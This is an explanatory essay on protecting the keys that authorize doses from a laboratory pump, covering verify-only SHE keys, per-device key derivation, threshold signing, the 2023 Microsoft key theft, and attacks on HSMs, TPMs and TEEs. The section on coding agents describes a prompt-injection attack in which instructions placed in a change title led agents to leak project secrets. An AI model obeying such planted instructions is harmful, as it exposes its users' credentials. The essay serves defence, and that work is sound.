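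The missing flag, VERIFY_ONLY, comes from an extension called GM-SHE+. NXP's *Getting Started with CSEc Security Module*, a 2018 guide to its S32K1 car microcontrollers, explains that a chip will not generate tags with a key that has this flag. The flag is available only if someone enabled the feature when first partitioning the chip's memory. NXP's *Getting Started with EdgeLock Accelerator (CSEC) on MCX E24x* (2025) gives the same condition for a family of industrial microcontrollers, which are closer to what a pump would contain.

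| Version | Can an ordinary MAC key be verify-only? | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|---|
| SHE 1.1 | No | Use another arrangement |
| NXP S32K1 and MCX E24x | Yes | Enable the feature when partitioning the memory, then set the flag on each key |
| NXP S32K3 | Yes | Set the flag when loading each key |
| Arm PSA Crypto 1.0 | Yes | Give the key the verify flag without the sign flag |

A manufacturer can easily leave the flag off by accident. In *S32K3 SHE key update*, JiayuZhou asked NXP whether the newer S32K3 chips could still work with tools that did not support the flag. An NXP engineer replied that the flag is optional and that a chip behaves as plain SHE if the flag stays at zero. In the encrypted message that loads a key, the flag occupies a bit that plain SHE always sets to zero. A loading tool written for plain SHE will therefore appear to work, but it will leave the pump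 with a key that the pump can use to approve its own requests. The laboratory can check whether the flag is set by having a finished pump try to make a tag with the key, which should produce an error if it is.

SHE keys work only with AES, so a pump using one would use AES-CMAC instead of HMAC. This would shrink the tag to 16 bytes and the token to 63 bytes.

### A second copy of the same key

Plain SHE does have one key that can check tags but not make them, and the chip uses that key to verify its start-up software. Using it for the pump's approvals as well would be a mistake, because the issuer would need a copy, and SHE lets anyone who knows the key replace the reference value the chip checks its start-up software against. An attacker who stole the key from the issuer could get the pump to accept altered software as well as forged tokens.

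In *S32K314 HSE SHE SecureBoot CMAC Update*, Daniel_Park wanted a controller to compute the reference value for new software, but the chip would not generate a tag with the start-up key. An NXP engineer suggested either loading the same key into an ordinary slot and computing the tag there, or computing the tag elsewhere and sending it with the update. Using an ordinary slot removes the protection, because any software on the controller that can use the slot can then make valid tags. The engineer favoured computing the tag before distribution, which leaves the controller unable to make one.

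Code posted in *Issue with FLASH_Write Not Programming CMAC Tag in S32K344 Advanced Secure Boot* likewise stores one AES key twice, with one copy allowed to sign and the other only to verify. This is convenient during development, when the same chip does both. In a pump on sale, restricting one copy to verification would not protect the key from misuse, because an attacker would use the copy that can sign.

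The flag restricts only one slot in one chip, so the laboratory has to account for every copy of the key's value. These may include a file that the loading tool left behind or a key in Arm's interface that software has permission to export. The laboratory also has to account for anyone who can reload the slot, because SHE lets a person who knows either the slot's current key or the chip's master key load it again with different flags. The pump's software should not be able to read either key. Write protection blocks reloading, but it is irreversible under SHE, so the laboratory could never replace *K*.

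### One key for each pump

Suppose a manufacturer sells 5,000 pumps with the same *K*, and someone buys one, opens it and reads the key. They can now forge tokens for all 5,000. The verify-only flag doesn't help because the attacker has the key itself. If the laboratories replace *K* one at a time, the attacker can still forge tokens for every pump that has the old key.

The manufacturer can avoid this by deriving a separate key for each pump from a master key:

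Kᵢ = HMAC(K_master, device i)

A protected computer at the factory calculates K₁₇ from K_master and the pump's number, 17, and loads only K₁₇ into that pump. The issuer also has K_master, so it can calculate any pump's key when it needs to make a token instead of storing 5,000 keys. An attacker who extracts K₁₇ cannot calculate K_master from it, for the same reason that nobody can recover an HMAC key from a tag, and without K_master they cannot calculate K₁₈.

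Suppose each pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its key to an attacker in any year. The chance that at least one of the 5,000 does so is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

| | One shared *K* | A separate Kᵢ for each pump |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps exposed by one extraction | 5,000 | 1 |
| Chance per year of exposing every pump through one pump's key | 39% | None |
| Average number of pumps exposed per year | About 1,970 | 0.5 |
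| Pumps that need a new key after one extraction | 5,000 | 1 |
| Pumps exposed if someone steals the issuer's key | 5,000 | 5,000 |

An attacker with a pump on their bench gains little from its key, because they could run the motor by connecting a battery to it. The key matters more if the pump returns to service, because the attacker can then forge tokens for it remotely. When each pump has its own key, a verify-only copy also contains a break-in at one pump nearly as well as a signature does.

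The drawback of this method, shown in the last row of the table, is that every device key depends on K_master. K_master should therefore be in the issuer's hardware, which should also calculate and use Kᵢ internally. If the hardware returned Kᵢ to the issuing software, compromised software could step through the device numbers and collect all 5,000 keys in a few seconds. If the derivation includes a version number as well as the device number, the laboratory can give pump 17 a new key without changing K_master.

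SHE uses a related scheme in which the chip maker gives each chip its own random secret during manufacture, and the chip derives internal keys by combining that secret with fixed constants. AUTOSAR requires that the secret not come from the serial number alone, since anyone who could read the number could then calculate the secret. Ganesan applies the same separation to agents, with a different key for each pair of agent and service, so a key stolen from one connection does not work at any other service.

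### MACs and signatures compared

With a signature, the pump doesn't need to hold any secret, but signatures take more space and time. The table compares HMAC with Ed25519, a common signature scheme, and with ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a signature scheme that NIST standardised in 2024 to resist quantum computers. The speeds are rough figures for well-optimised software on a small 32-bit processor running at 100 MHz.

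| | HMAC-SHA-256 | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of tag or signature | 32 bytes | 64 bytes | 2,420 bytes |
| Size of the pump's token | 79 bytes | 111 bytes | 2,467 bytes |
| Key stored in the pump | 32 bytes, secret | 32 bytes, public | 1,312 bytes, public |
| Time to check | About 0.1 ms | About 10 ms | 10–20 ms |
| Evidence for an outsider that the issuer approved | No | Yes, if nobody stole the private key | Yes, if nobody stole the private key |
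| Effect of a large quantum computer | Remains secure | Attacker can forge | Remains secure, as far as anyone knows |

A delay of 10 milliseconds hardly matters to the pump, but it would matter to a car's brake controller that checks hundreds of messages a second. Hardware widens the speed gap between MACs and signatures further. SHE requires each AES operation to take less than 2 microseconds, so the four operations needed for the pump's message, including one to derive CMAC's subkeys, take under 8 microseconds. Signature size is also a serious obstacle in a car, where an Ed25519 signature would fill 8 classic CAN messages and an ML-DSA-44 signature 303. This is a good reason for carmakers to keep using MACs, but it doesn't apply to a pump on a laboratory network.

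Signatures are better than tags for settling disputes. If the pump's manufacturer claims that nobody approved a dose, the laboratory can show an outside expert the signed token and the issuer's public key. A tag made with a verify-only key is weaker evidence, because the expert would have to trust that the pump's hardware had the right setting that day and that no other slot held the key. Even a signature proves only that the private key was used, not which person or program used it.

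Quantum computers threaten today's common signatures, such as Ed25519, because Shor's algorithm would let an attacker calculate the private key from the public key, though no existing machine is large enough to do this. The best general quantum attack on a MAC is a faster search for the key, which would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps against a 256-bit HMAC key. AES-CMAC with a 128-bit key has less margin, but the quantum search is hard to divide among many machines, and NIST still considers AES-128 acceptable.

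An attacker who records today's short-lived tokens and breaks the key in 2040 gains nothing if no pump still trusts that key. But laboratory equipment can stay in use for twenty years, so a pump with an Ed25519 public key fixed permanently in its memory could still be in use when Ed25519 is no longer secure. In a draft timetable from 2024, NIST proposed disallowing Ed25519 signatures after 2035. A new pump should therefore use signatures and leave enough room in its token format and memory for ML-DSA. A MAC with a separate key for each pump is the better choice if the controller has only an AES circuit or the network can't carry 64 extra bytes.

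### Splitting the signing key

With an ordinary signature, the security of the tokens still depends on one private key held by the issuer. Threshold signing splits that key so that no single machine ever holds all of it.

The usual method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point leaves the slope open. Let the private key be *d*. A dealer chooses a random number *a*, and gives party *j* the share:

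dⱼ = d + a·j (mod p)

Here *p* is a large prime number, and "mod p" means taking the remainder after division by *p*. With toy values *d* = 7, *a* = 5 and *p* = 23, the three shares are 12, 17 and 22. The first two parties can recover the key as 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. A thief who has only the share 12 learns nothing about *d*, because for every possible *d* some slope *a* would give a share of 12.

If the parties actually rebuilt *d* to sign each token, the machine that did so would become a single point of failure again. Ed25519 allows them to avoid this because its signatures are made by addition. Part of each signature is the number z = r + h·d, where *r* is a fresh secret for this one signature and *h* is a hash that covers the message. The first two parties can compute their parts separately:

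z = (r₁ + 2h·d₁) + (r₂ − h·d₂)

Each party sends only its own bracket, and the sum is the number that a signer with the whole key would have produced using r = r₁ + r₂. The FROST protocol, published as RFC 9591 in 2024, adds an earlier round in which the parties commit to their random values, so that a dishonest party can't choose its value to suit the other's. The pump checks the result as an ordinary Ed25519 signature and needs no new software.

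If each party has an independent 1% chance of being compromised by an attacker in a year, the chance that at least two are compromised is about 0.03%. The laboratory can also still approve doses while one machine is down. If each party is independently available 99% of the time, at least two are available 99.97% of the time.

These figures assume that the parties fail independently. If the issuer and the laboratory's safety server have the same administrator, an attacker who steals that administrator's account gets two shares. The second party must also check each request independently. A safety server that signs whatever the issuer sends will protect the key from theft at the issuer but won't prevent a compromised issuer from approving 400 mL. Unless the parties generate the shares jointly, the dealer that creates them has the complete key at the start, and an attacker who controls that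 machine can copy it.

A laboratory with only a few approvers could give each an ordinary private key and have the pump require two signatures. This adds 64 bytes and about 10 milliseconds, but the token then shows which two approvers signed, which a threshold signature does not. Splitting one key makes more sense when the manufacturer can't change the pumps or when every byte matters.

### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

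In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of senior US officials using tokens they had signed themselves with a private key that Microsoft created in 2016. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the attack to Storm-0558, a group it considers affiliated with the Chinese government. The group reached mailboxes at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts, including those of the commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. It obtained about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

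The forged tokens passed because their signatures were correct. A short expiry time does not help against this attack, since whoever has the signing key also sets the expiry. A forger with the pump issuer's key could likewise request a nonce from the pump, choose a higher counter and name any volume. All ten of the pump's checks would pass unless a stored limit, such as the daily total, stopped the dose.

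Two failures made the theft much more damaging. First, Microsoft delayed retiring the key, which it had planned to do in March 2021. It replaced this type of key by hand, stopped after a major outage linked to that process in 2021, and had no alert for keys that were too old. Second, Microsoft's email service accepted the key for business accounts, although it was meant only for consumer accounts. Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list without properly updating the software that checked tokens to distinguish them.

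A pump could have the same fault if it trusted one public key for the laboratory's approvals and another for the manufacturer's maintenance commands. Its verifier must record what each key may authorize and reject a dose signed with the maintenance key, even if the signature is valid. It should also store an expiry date for each key, because whoever signs a token chooses the dates inside it.

The State Department noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June, before Microsoft had detected the forgeries. The next day it received several alerts from a rule it had built on a log available only to customers with a premium licence. Microsoft then found that its identity system had never issued the tokens. The pump's issuer can look for the same discrepancy by comparing the tokens it issued with those the pumps accepted. The counter may also reveal a forgery, because a pump that accepts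 a forged token numbered 812 will refuse the genuine 812 when it arrives.

By the time the report appeared, Microsoft had considered 46 explanations and still did not know how the key was stolen. In September 2023 it had suggested that the key leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. It later acknowledged that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. Because the method is unknown, nobody can say whether better hardware would have prevented the theft, although the Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

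The group's earlier break-in at Microsoft shows how much more access a key can give than a token. In 2021 the group captured an engineer's authentication token and replayed it to gain that engineer's access to the company's network. The 2016 key, combined with the checking fault, gave the group access to essentially any mailbox in Microsoft's hosted email service. Security researchers also link the group to the 2011 theft of secret keys behind RSA's SecurID, whose devices generate login codes for tens of millions of users. Each device had its own secret, so losing one would not have exposed the others, but this gave no protection once thieves reached a central store of the secrets.

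### Credentials stolen around coding agents

Thefts from developers who use coding agents have so far mostly involved passwords, API keys and access tokens rather than the keys used to sign tokens, but any secret in a readable file can be stolen in the same way. Ganesan summarises published analyses of several incidents from 2025 and 2026. In one, attackers released malicious versions of Nx, a software build tool, which collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The malicious code used AI command-line tools it found on those machines to search for secrets. If the pump's *K* had been in a readable file on one of them, the search could have found it.

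A worm called Shai-Hulud spread by using the tokens it stole. It took developers' tokens for GitHub and for npm, a service for distributing code packages, and published infected versions of the packages those developers maintained. Each infected package could reach more developers and steal their tokens. The tokens lasted a long time and worked from any computer, so the worm did not need to stay on the victim's machine.

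In a 2026 attack known as Comment and Control, the attacker put instructions in the title of a proposed change to a project. Several coding agents that ran automatically on proposed changes followed the instructions and leaked the project's secrets through the code-hosting service itself, so the attacker did not need to run any code on the victim's machine. The agents could leak the secrets because they could read them. An agent that can read *K* could likewise leak it, which would let the attacker approve anything. Giving the agent only a token for 40 mL limits the leak to that token.

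Many secrets become public without an attack. Ganesan cites a survey that found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. Of these, 24,008 were in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, and 2,117 of those still worked. Hardware that never releases a key would keep it out of such files and prevent a worm from copying it for use elsewhere. Malware still running on the developer's machine could nevertheless use the hardware to sign.

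## The hardware that keeps the keys and how well it has held

Malware cannot copy a key that stays inside hardware, but few keys are always kept there. Someone has to create the key, deliver it, perhaps back it up and eventually replace it, and ordinary software can read it during these steps.

### The life of one key

K₁₇ is the secret key pump 17 uses to check its approvals. A hardware security module (HSM) at the factory derives it from K_master. An HSM is a hardened computer or plug-in card that stores keys and performs operations with them on request. The HSM's own random generator produced K_master, so no outside software has ever had access to it. This is the safest way to create a key, provided the generator works. In 2017 researchers found that an Infineon library in many TPMs and smart cards produced RSA keys with so much structure that an attacker could calculate the private key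 from the public one. The flaw affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, even though the private keys had never left the chips.

K₁₇ then has to get from the factory's HSM into the pump. If the HSM gives the bare key to a loading program, anyone who controls the workstation running it can copy the key. The HSM should instead encrypt K₁₇ so that only the pump's chip can read it, but then the chip needs an earlier secret to decrypt it. In the car industry, according to *Automotive HSMs* (Medam and Bruce, 2026), the chip maker typically injects the first keys while testing the silicon or finishing the device, and the carmaker may add its own later. The pump's manufacturer would likewise depend on the chip maker for the first secret.

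Once inside, K₁₇ sits in memory that the pump's main processor cannot address. This memory is small, so some chips store one root secret and derive other keys from it as needed, while others reconstruct a secret from tiny manufacturing differences in the silicon. A TPM can store its keys on the computer's disk, encrypted under a key that stays inside the TPM. Software can copy or delete those files but cannot decrypt them.

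To use the key, the pump's software puts a request, such as "check this tag with key 4", in a shared buffer. The security module checks that the command is on its list, that the buffer's address and size are valid, and that key 4 permits the operation. It then does the calculation internally, so the software handles only the request and the result.

The issuer can derive K₁₇ again if it is lost, but K_master needs a backup because losing it would leave 5,000 pumps without approvals. An HSM can export K_master in encrypted form to a second HSM, and the laboratory can split the key that encrypts the backup among several people's smart cards. The software that stores the backup then handles only ciphertext, and an attacker would need enough of the cards to reconstruct the encryption key.

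Hardware that shares a secret with another chip can also fail with no backup. During the work for *Hello Again*, a laptop's flash chip broke. It shared a secret with the processor, which would not accept a new secret, so soldering in a replacement chip would not have helped. The maker's only repair process was to replace the whole main board.

When the laboratory replaces K₁₇, the issuer sends the pump a new key in encrypted form. If the old key encrypts that message, an attacker who has the old key can read the new one, so a separate loading key is better. The laboratory must also plan storage for keys, because many chips have a fixed number of key slots.

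Destroying a key means erasing every copy. Deleting a file from an ordinary flash drive may leave the old data in place, because the drive writes new data elsewhere. Encrypted backups are easier to handle, because destroying the key that encrypts them makes them all useless at once. Neither deleting files this way nor destroying the backup key removes an unencrypted copy of K₁₇ that a loading workstation saved years earlier.

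### Five kinds of hardware

A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip like those in bank cards. An automotive HSM is a security block inside a car's microcontroller, and SHE is a simple example. The table compares these with data-centre HSMs, TPMs and TEEs. Products vary widely within each column.

| | Data-centre HSM | TPM | Secure element | Automotive HSM | TEE on a server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
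| Isolation from host software | Strong: a separate computer | Strong: a separate chip or security processor | Strong: a separate chip | Usually a separate core on the same chip | Weaker: shares the main processor |
| Resistance to physical attack | High in the better models, which erase keys when someone opens them | Moderate | High | Low to moderate | Low |
| Monotonic counters | In some models | Yes, but slow | In many models | Yes, often for firmware versions | Usually needs an outside counter |
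| Policy on the use of a key | Permissions, and custom code in some models | A fixed set of conditions, such as a PIN | Small programs in some models | Permissions for each key | Any program |
| Speed | Thousands of signatures a second | A few to tens of signatures a second | A few to tens of signatures a second | Microseconds for one AES operation | Close to ordinary software |
| Typical use | Banks, certificate authorities | PC login and disk encryption | Bank cards, passports, phones | Checking car software and messages | Private computing in the cloud |

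Medam and Bruce consider TPMs too slow for most real-time work in cars and poorly suited to the industry's costs and long product lives. They also show that the term "automotive HSM" covers several designs. Some have their own processor core and memory, while others share memory or encryption circuits with the rest of the chip. The cheapest are mostly firmware running on a general-purpose core, where a configuration error can expose the keys. A pump manufacturer should therefore find out which kind it is buying.

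A separate TPM chip connects to the processor over exposed wires, and someone who opens the case can eavesdrop on them. A firmware TPM has no such wires, but its separate flash chip creates a different weakness.

Of the types in the table, only a TEE can easily run the issuer's whole policy check where the key is kept. Recent attacks have also affected TEEs the most.

### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

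Buyers usually judge such hardware by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Independent laboratories test a product against one of four levels:

1. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and correct operation. A software library with no physical protection of its own can pass.
2. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show evidence of tampering, and requires operators to log in by role.
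3. Level 3 requires a strong enclosure that erases the keys if someone opens a cover. Operators log in individually, and keys enter or leave encrypted, in separate parts or over a protected channel.
4. Level 4 requires the module to detect intrusion from any direction and to withstand abnormal voltage, abnormal temperature and induced faults.

"FIPS-validated" on a pump could therefore refer to a Level 1 library running on its main processor. The certificate also covers only particular versions of the hardware and firmware. FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to NIST's historical list in September 2026, so new purchases should have a certificate under its successor, FIPS 140-3.

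FIPS 140-3 has two omissions that matter for authorization tokens. NIST had not set pass marks for side-channel leakage when it began validating products under the standard, so even a Level 3 certificate might not cover it. The standard also doesn't test whether requests to a module make sense, only who may log in, so a Level 4 HSM will authenticate an approval for 400 mL if an authorized program requests it.

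### How hardware vouches for a key

Suppose the laboratory switches to signatures. Before it installs the issuer's public key in its pumps, it wants evidence that the private key is inside hardware and cannot leave. Key attestation provides that evidence. With a TPM, it works as follows:

1. The TPM's maker gives each chip a unique identity key and signs a certificate for the public half.
2. The issuer's TPM generates the signing key. It records whether it created the key itself and whether the key may ever move to another device.
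3. The TPM also generates an attestation key, which it uses only for statements that it composes itself. The laboratory encrypts a random secret so that only a TPM with both the certified identity key and this attestation key can recover it. A correct reply shows that the two keys are in the same chip.
4. The laboratory sends a nonce. The TPM uses the attestation key to sign a statement that contains the nonce and a hash of the signing key's public half and recorded properties.
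5. The laboratory checks the maker's certificate, the signature, the nonce and the hash. It then checks that the properties forbid the key from leaving.

Attestation relies on the maker's certification of the chip and the chip's signed statement about the key. If the maker certified a defective chip, or if somebody extracted an attestation key, the laboratory can receive a valid attestation for a key that is stored in a file rather than in the chip.

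A genuine attestation still proves nothing about the software requesting signatures. Malware on the issuer can use the same key without changing the attestation. A TPM can partly address this by recording hashes of the software the computer loads and releasing a key only if the hashes match expected values.

TEEs report directly on the software inside them. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes the report that SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for protecting a whole virtual machine from the computer that hosts it, produces. The report contains the machine's configuration, a hash of its initial memory and the version of AMD's firmware. The processor signs the report with its own key, and AMD publishes certificates that link this key to AMD's root key.

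*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology, cautions that such a report proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct. If the issuer's program has a bug that approves 400 mL, the report will still correctly identify that program. An attacker could also take over the issuer an hour after it passed its check. *TPM-Attest* (2026), a design for detecting cheats in computer games, confirmed in tests that checks made when a program loads cannot detect code injected into its memory later.

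### Flaws in the command interface

The easiest way to get a key out of hardware is to make a request that its designers failed to forbid. In 2003 Jolyon Clulow showed that software could do this through PKCS #11, a standard set of commands for HSMs and security tokens. One command exports a key in encrypted form, and another decrypts data. If the same key has permission for both, software can export a secret key encrypted under it and then have the hardware decrypt the result as ordinary data, which reveals the secret key even though every command works as specified. The remedy is to give each key a single purpose, as with the pump's separate keys for approvals and reports.

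Ordinary programming errors can be worse. In 2019 Jean-Baptiste Bédrune and Gabriel Campana of Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, reported flaws that let them take over a major vendor's HSM remotely and read all its secrets. The vendor issued an update. An HSM's firmware processes requests from software that may be hostile, so an HSM that accepts only a few simple commands is safer than one that accepts many.

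Attackers may also bypass the commands. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) examined ten published attacks on car components. Seven used a debugging, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four included an attack on a cryptographic calculation. A pump manufacturer should check that it has locked the debug port before it considers attacks that require laboratory equipment.

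### Side channels

A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as how long a calculation takes, how much power it uses or what radio waves it emits. Some can be exploited from a distance. In 2019 Moghimi and colleagues published TPM-FAIL, which recovered signing keys from small timing differences in Intel's firmware TPM and a separate TPM chip from STMicroelectronics. The chip was certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security. Over a fast network, the researchers recovered a server's key from Intel's TPM in about five hours. Intel fixed its TPM with a firmware update.

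Other attacks require physical access to the device. In 2024 Thomas Roche of NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, which used electromagnetic emissions to recover private keys from Infineon secure elements, including those in YubiKeys, a popular series of login devices. Roche had to open the device and use equipment that cost about €11,000, but he needed only a few minutes of measurements. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level certifications, and Yubico could not update the firmware of YubiKeys it had already sold.

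EUCLEAK shows the limits of certification, but it is also fairly good evidence that secure elements protect keys well. The attack required expensive equipment, considerable skill and physical possession of each device. If every pump has its own key, a successful attack gives control of only one pump.

### Induced faults

An attacker can also disturb a chip while it is running. A brief change in voltage or an electromagnetic pulse may make a processor skip an instruction, perhaps the one that acts on a failed signature check. Breier and Hou report that voltage equipment costs tens of dollars or more, and electromagnetic equipment a few hundred. One attack they cite extracted a complete copy of a controller's firmware in about three days. Processors built for functional safety, which run two cores in step and compare the results, have also proved vulnerable. Their designers planned for random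 faults, but an attacker can time a fault deliberately and retry if it fails.

The rollback in *Hello Again* induced faults in the flash chip that protects a firmware TPM's saved state. When the researchers disturbed the voltage, flash chips from Winbond leaked the secret key that authenticates their counters. Winbond has more than a quarter of the market for this type of chip. The researchers did not need that key on AMD machines, because AMD's processors never checked that the counter had gone up. A device on the wires between processor and flash could therefore block the increase unnoticed. The two computers that accepted an old copy of the saved state without these attacks were AMD desktops without protected flash.

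The researchers could then reset the TPM's limit on wrong guesses. Trying every four-digit Windows PIN took at most 40 hours, compared with 69 days under the delay that Microsoft documents. For a six-digit PIN that unlocks an encrypted disk at startup, the maximum fell from 19 years to 20 days. The attack extracted no keys from the TPM, but anyone with the right PIN can use the keys it protects. If a technician's four-digit PIN unlocked the key that approves doses, a thief who had the computer for a weekend could find the PIN and approve any number of doses.

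None of the vendors had committed to fixing the underlying faults. Winbond was considering a new version of its chip, and AMD had passed the report on for internal review. Microsoft rated the problem moderate and agreed to raise its recommended minimum PIN from four digits to six, which lengthens the Windows attack to 168 days.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

In September and October 2025, researchers published three attacks on server TEEs. Each used an interposer, a small circuit that fits between a computer's memory module and its slot. A TEE encrypts what it writes to memory, and designers had hoped this would protect the data from anyone tapping the connection between processor and memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* that an interposition set-up cost around $170,000 in 2020. They built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering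 irons.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with the newer DDR5 memory |
| Cost of equipment | About $50 | About $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | The server's main board | The server's memory slots | The memory slots and control of the operating system |
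| What the researchers obtained | The ability to read and change memory protected by SGX | An Intel attestation key | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a program protected by SEV-SNP |

Battering RAM is the cheapest and most intrusive of these. Its interposer behaves normally while the computer starts, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, as The Hacker News (2025) reports. Intel and AMD had fixed an earlier attack by the same group in firmware, but *Past the Perimeter* (2026), TU Graz's summary of a talk on the work, explains that redirecting addresses while the machine is running defeats those fixes. The attacker needs only limited physical access to the main board, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work.

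WireTap and TEE.fail are passive attacks. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes.

Listening works because the encryption is deterministic. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires each time. An observer cannot read the data but can recognise a repeated value, and a signing program that repeatedly looks up values in a small table reveals its private key through the pattern of lookups. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies deterministic encryption as a major cause of both Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Intel's older SGX for personal computers resisted these attacks because its encryption varied with every write.

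Intel gave up that protection to make TEEs practical on servers. The older design could encrypt 512 MB of memory, and the newer one 1 TB. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a general move towards TEEs with very low overhead but less resistance to physical attack. For example, the encrypted link between a protected processor and a graphics chip slows an 8-billion-parameter language model by less than 7%.

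The stolen attestation keys matter more than any data the researchers read. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, then used it to sign false reports for programs running without protection. They also passed off an attestation from another computer's NVIDIA graphics chip as their own. If the laboratory sends K_master to any issuer that presents a valid report, an attacker with one extracted key could sign a report for a program on an ordinary laptop and receive K_master there.

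The vendors do not plan to fix this on existing machines. In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks and that it would not list them as vulnerabilities. It recommended an integrity-checking mode on newer processors as additional protection against attacks that redirect addresses, but that mode does not stop the listening attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also rules out a mitigation because AMD considers physical attacks out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the encryption in current processors, so today's servers will probably stay vulnerable until their owners replace them.

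### Forged attestation without opening the case

Shen and Qin obtained a similar result in 2026 with software alone. They attacked AMD's EPYC Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Their attacker controls the host's software and can rewrite its firmware, which many servers allow through their remote management controller, without physical access.

AMD had tried to ensure that a flaw in old firmware could not compromise newer versions. Each processor contains a secret seed *s*, and each layer of firmware has a version number *v* from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the processor derives the secret for each version by hashing the seed repeatedly:

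secret for version v = H applied (255 − v) times to s

Firmware version 10 gets a secret produced by 245 successive hashes, and version 11 gets the result of 244. Version 11 can calculate version 10's secret by hashing its own once more, but version 10 cannot reverse a hash to get version 11's. An attacker who breaks version 10 should therefore be unable to sign reports as version 11.

The scheme fails if the attacker gets *s*. Shen and Qin ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had mentioned in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that store the seed but had not properly blocked it from changing them, which let them work out the seed. They could then sign a report for any firmware version, including ones AMD had not yet released. AMD acknowledged the first flaw and published a notice about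 it in May 2026. Shen and Qin recommend that future processors block writes to those fuses in hardware.

The attack applies to one generation of processors, and Shen and Qin do not claim that later generations have the same fault. But SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand this kind of attack, so AMD cannot dismiss it the way it dismissed TEE.fail.

### Remote attackers and people who hold the device

Non-exportable keys help most against an attacker who has only software access, because that attacker can no longer use the key once the laboratory cleans the machine. TPM-FAIL, the HSM takeover and the attack on Milan are exceptions, and each depended on a specific fault.

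Someone who holds the device has more time and more options. Breier and Hou distinguish an owner with unlimited access, a workshop with hours or days, a thief or intruder with minutes or hours, and an analyst who buys an identical unit to take apart. Locking pump 17 in a cabinet achieves little if other pumps share its key, because the analyst could extract the key from one of those.

The pump's owner may also be an attacker. A laboratory might want to dispense more than its licence allows, or to run a pump that the manufacturer has disabled for non-payment. It would have the pump for years and could ruin several spares while learning how to extract a key. No key-holding hardware is certain to withstand such an attack, although a secure element makes the attack expensive.

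Formal risk assessments often handle such attackers badly. Breier and Hou found that two of the three example methods in the car industry's security standard rate every attack that needs physical access as "very low" in feasibility. An attack through an open debug port on a key shared by a whole fleet gets the same rating as an attack on a key in a well-tested secure element. The third method can give the same electromagnetic attack any of its four ratings, depending on who the attacker is and whether the technique has already been published. Publication matters because the first attacker may need months of study, while later attackers need only the instructions and the equipment.

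### Whether a TEE should have to withstand physical attack

Most definitions of a TEE leave out physical attacks. *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025), a review, describes the usual attacker as someone who controls all of the host's software, including its operating system and firmware, with hardware attacks out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* points out that this has an odd result in the cloud, where one company normally owns both the building and the software that runs its customers' virtual machines. The customer has to trust the company not to tamper with the hardware while distrusting its software.

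This is less contradictory than it looks, because a stolen administrator's password can expose a cloud company's software to attackers anywhere in the world, while fitting an interposer requires someone to get into a guarded building and open the right server. A customer may reasonably fear the stolen password much more. Protecting against physical attacks would also mean bringing back the stronger encryption that limited the older SGX to 512 MB.

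The case against the exclusion comes from how people use TEEs. Chuang and colleagues describe blockchain networks that admit any computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is. These networks use TEEs so that they need not trust the operator, who is the person best placed to fit an interposer. Some designers still expect more protection than the vendors offer. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for private AI computing, appeared about eight months after TEE.fail and includes memory probing among the attacks it should withstand. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 results if the design runs on the affected processors.

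*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an attestation report contains no evidence that the machine is somewhere protected from physical attack. It proposes that the data centre also vouch for the machine, through certificates for the host's TPM. Chuang and colleagues also suggest accepting only listed processors in known locations, and Intel notes that a platform's owner can identify the machines it controls by their certificates. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends hosting the machine with a party that has no reason to cheat either side. All of these replace some trust in the chip with trust in an organisation, which makes a TEE less appealing to anyone who wanted to avoid trusting others.

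The vendors' documents accurately describe what their hardware can do, but an attestation report looks the same from a guarded data centre and a hobbyist's garage, so people may rely on it in both. Whether a TEE suits the laboratory depends on where the machine is. An issuer in a reputable cloud can reasonably use one to protect its key from remote attackers and stolen administrator accounts, provided that the laboratory checks where the machine is as well as what it runs. A current server-style TEE would be a poor place for the key of a pump on a bench, because everyone in the room can reach the pump. It would be better to use a secure element with a key unique to that pump, or to store only a public key, which would leave nothing in the pump worth extracting.

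## When compromised software asks the hardware for an approval

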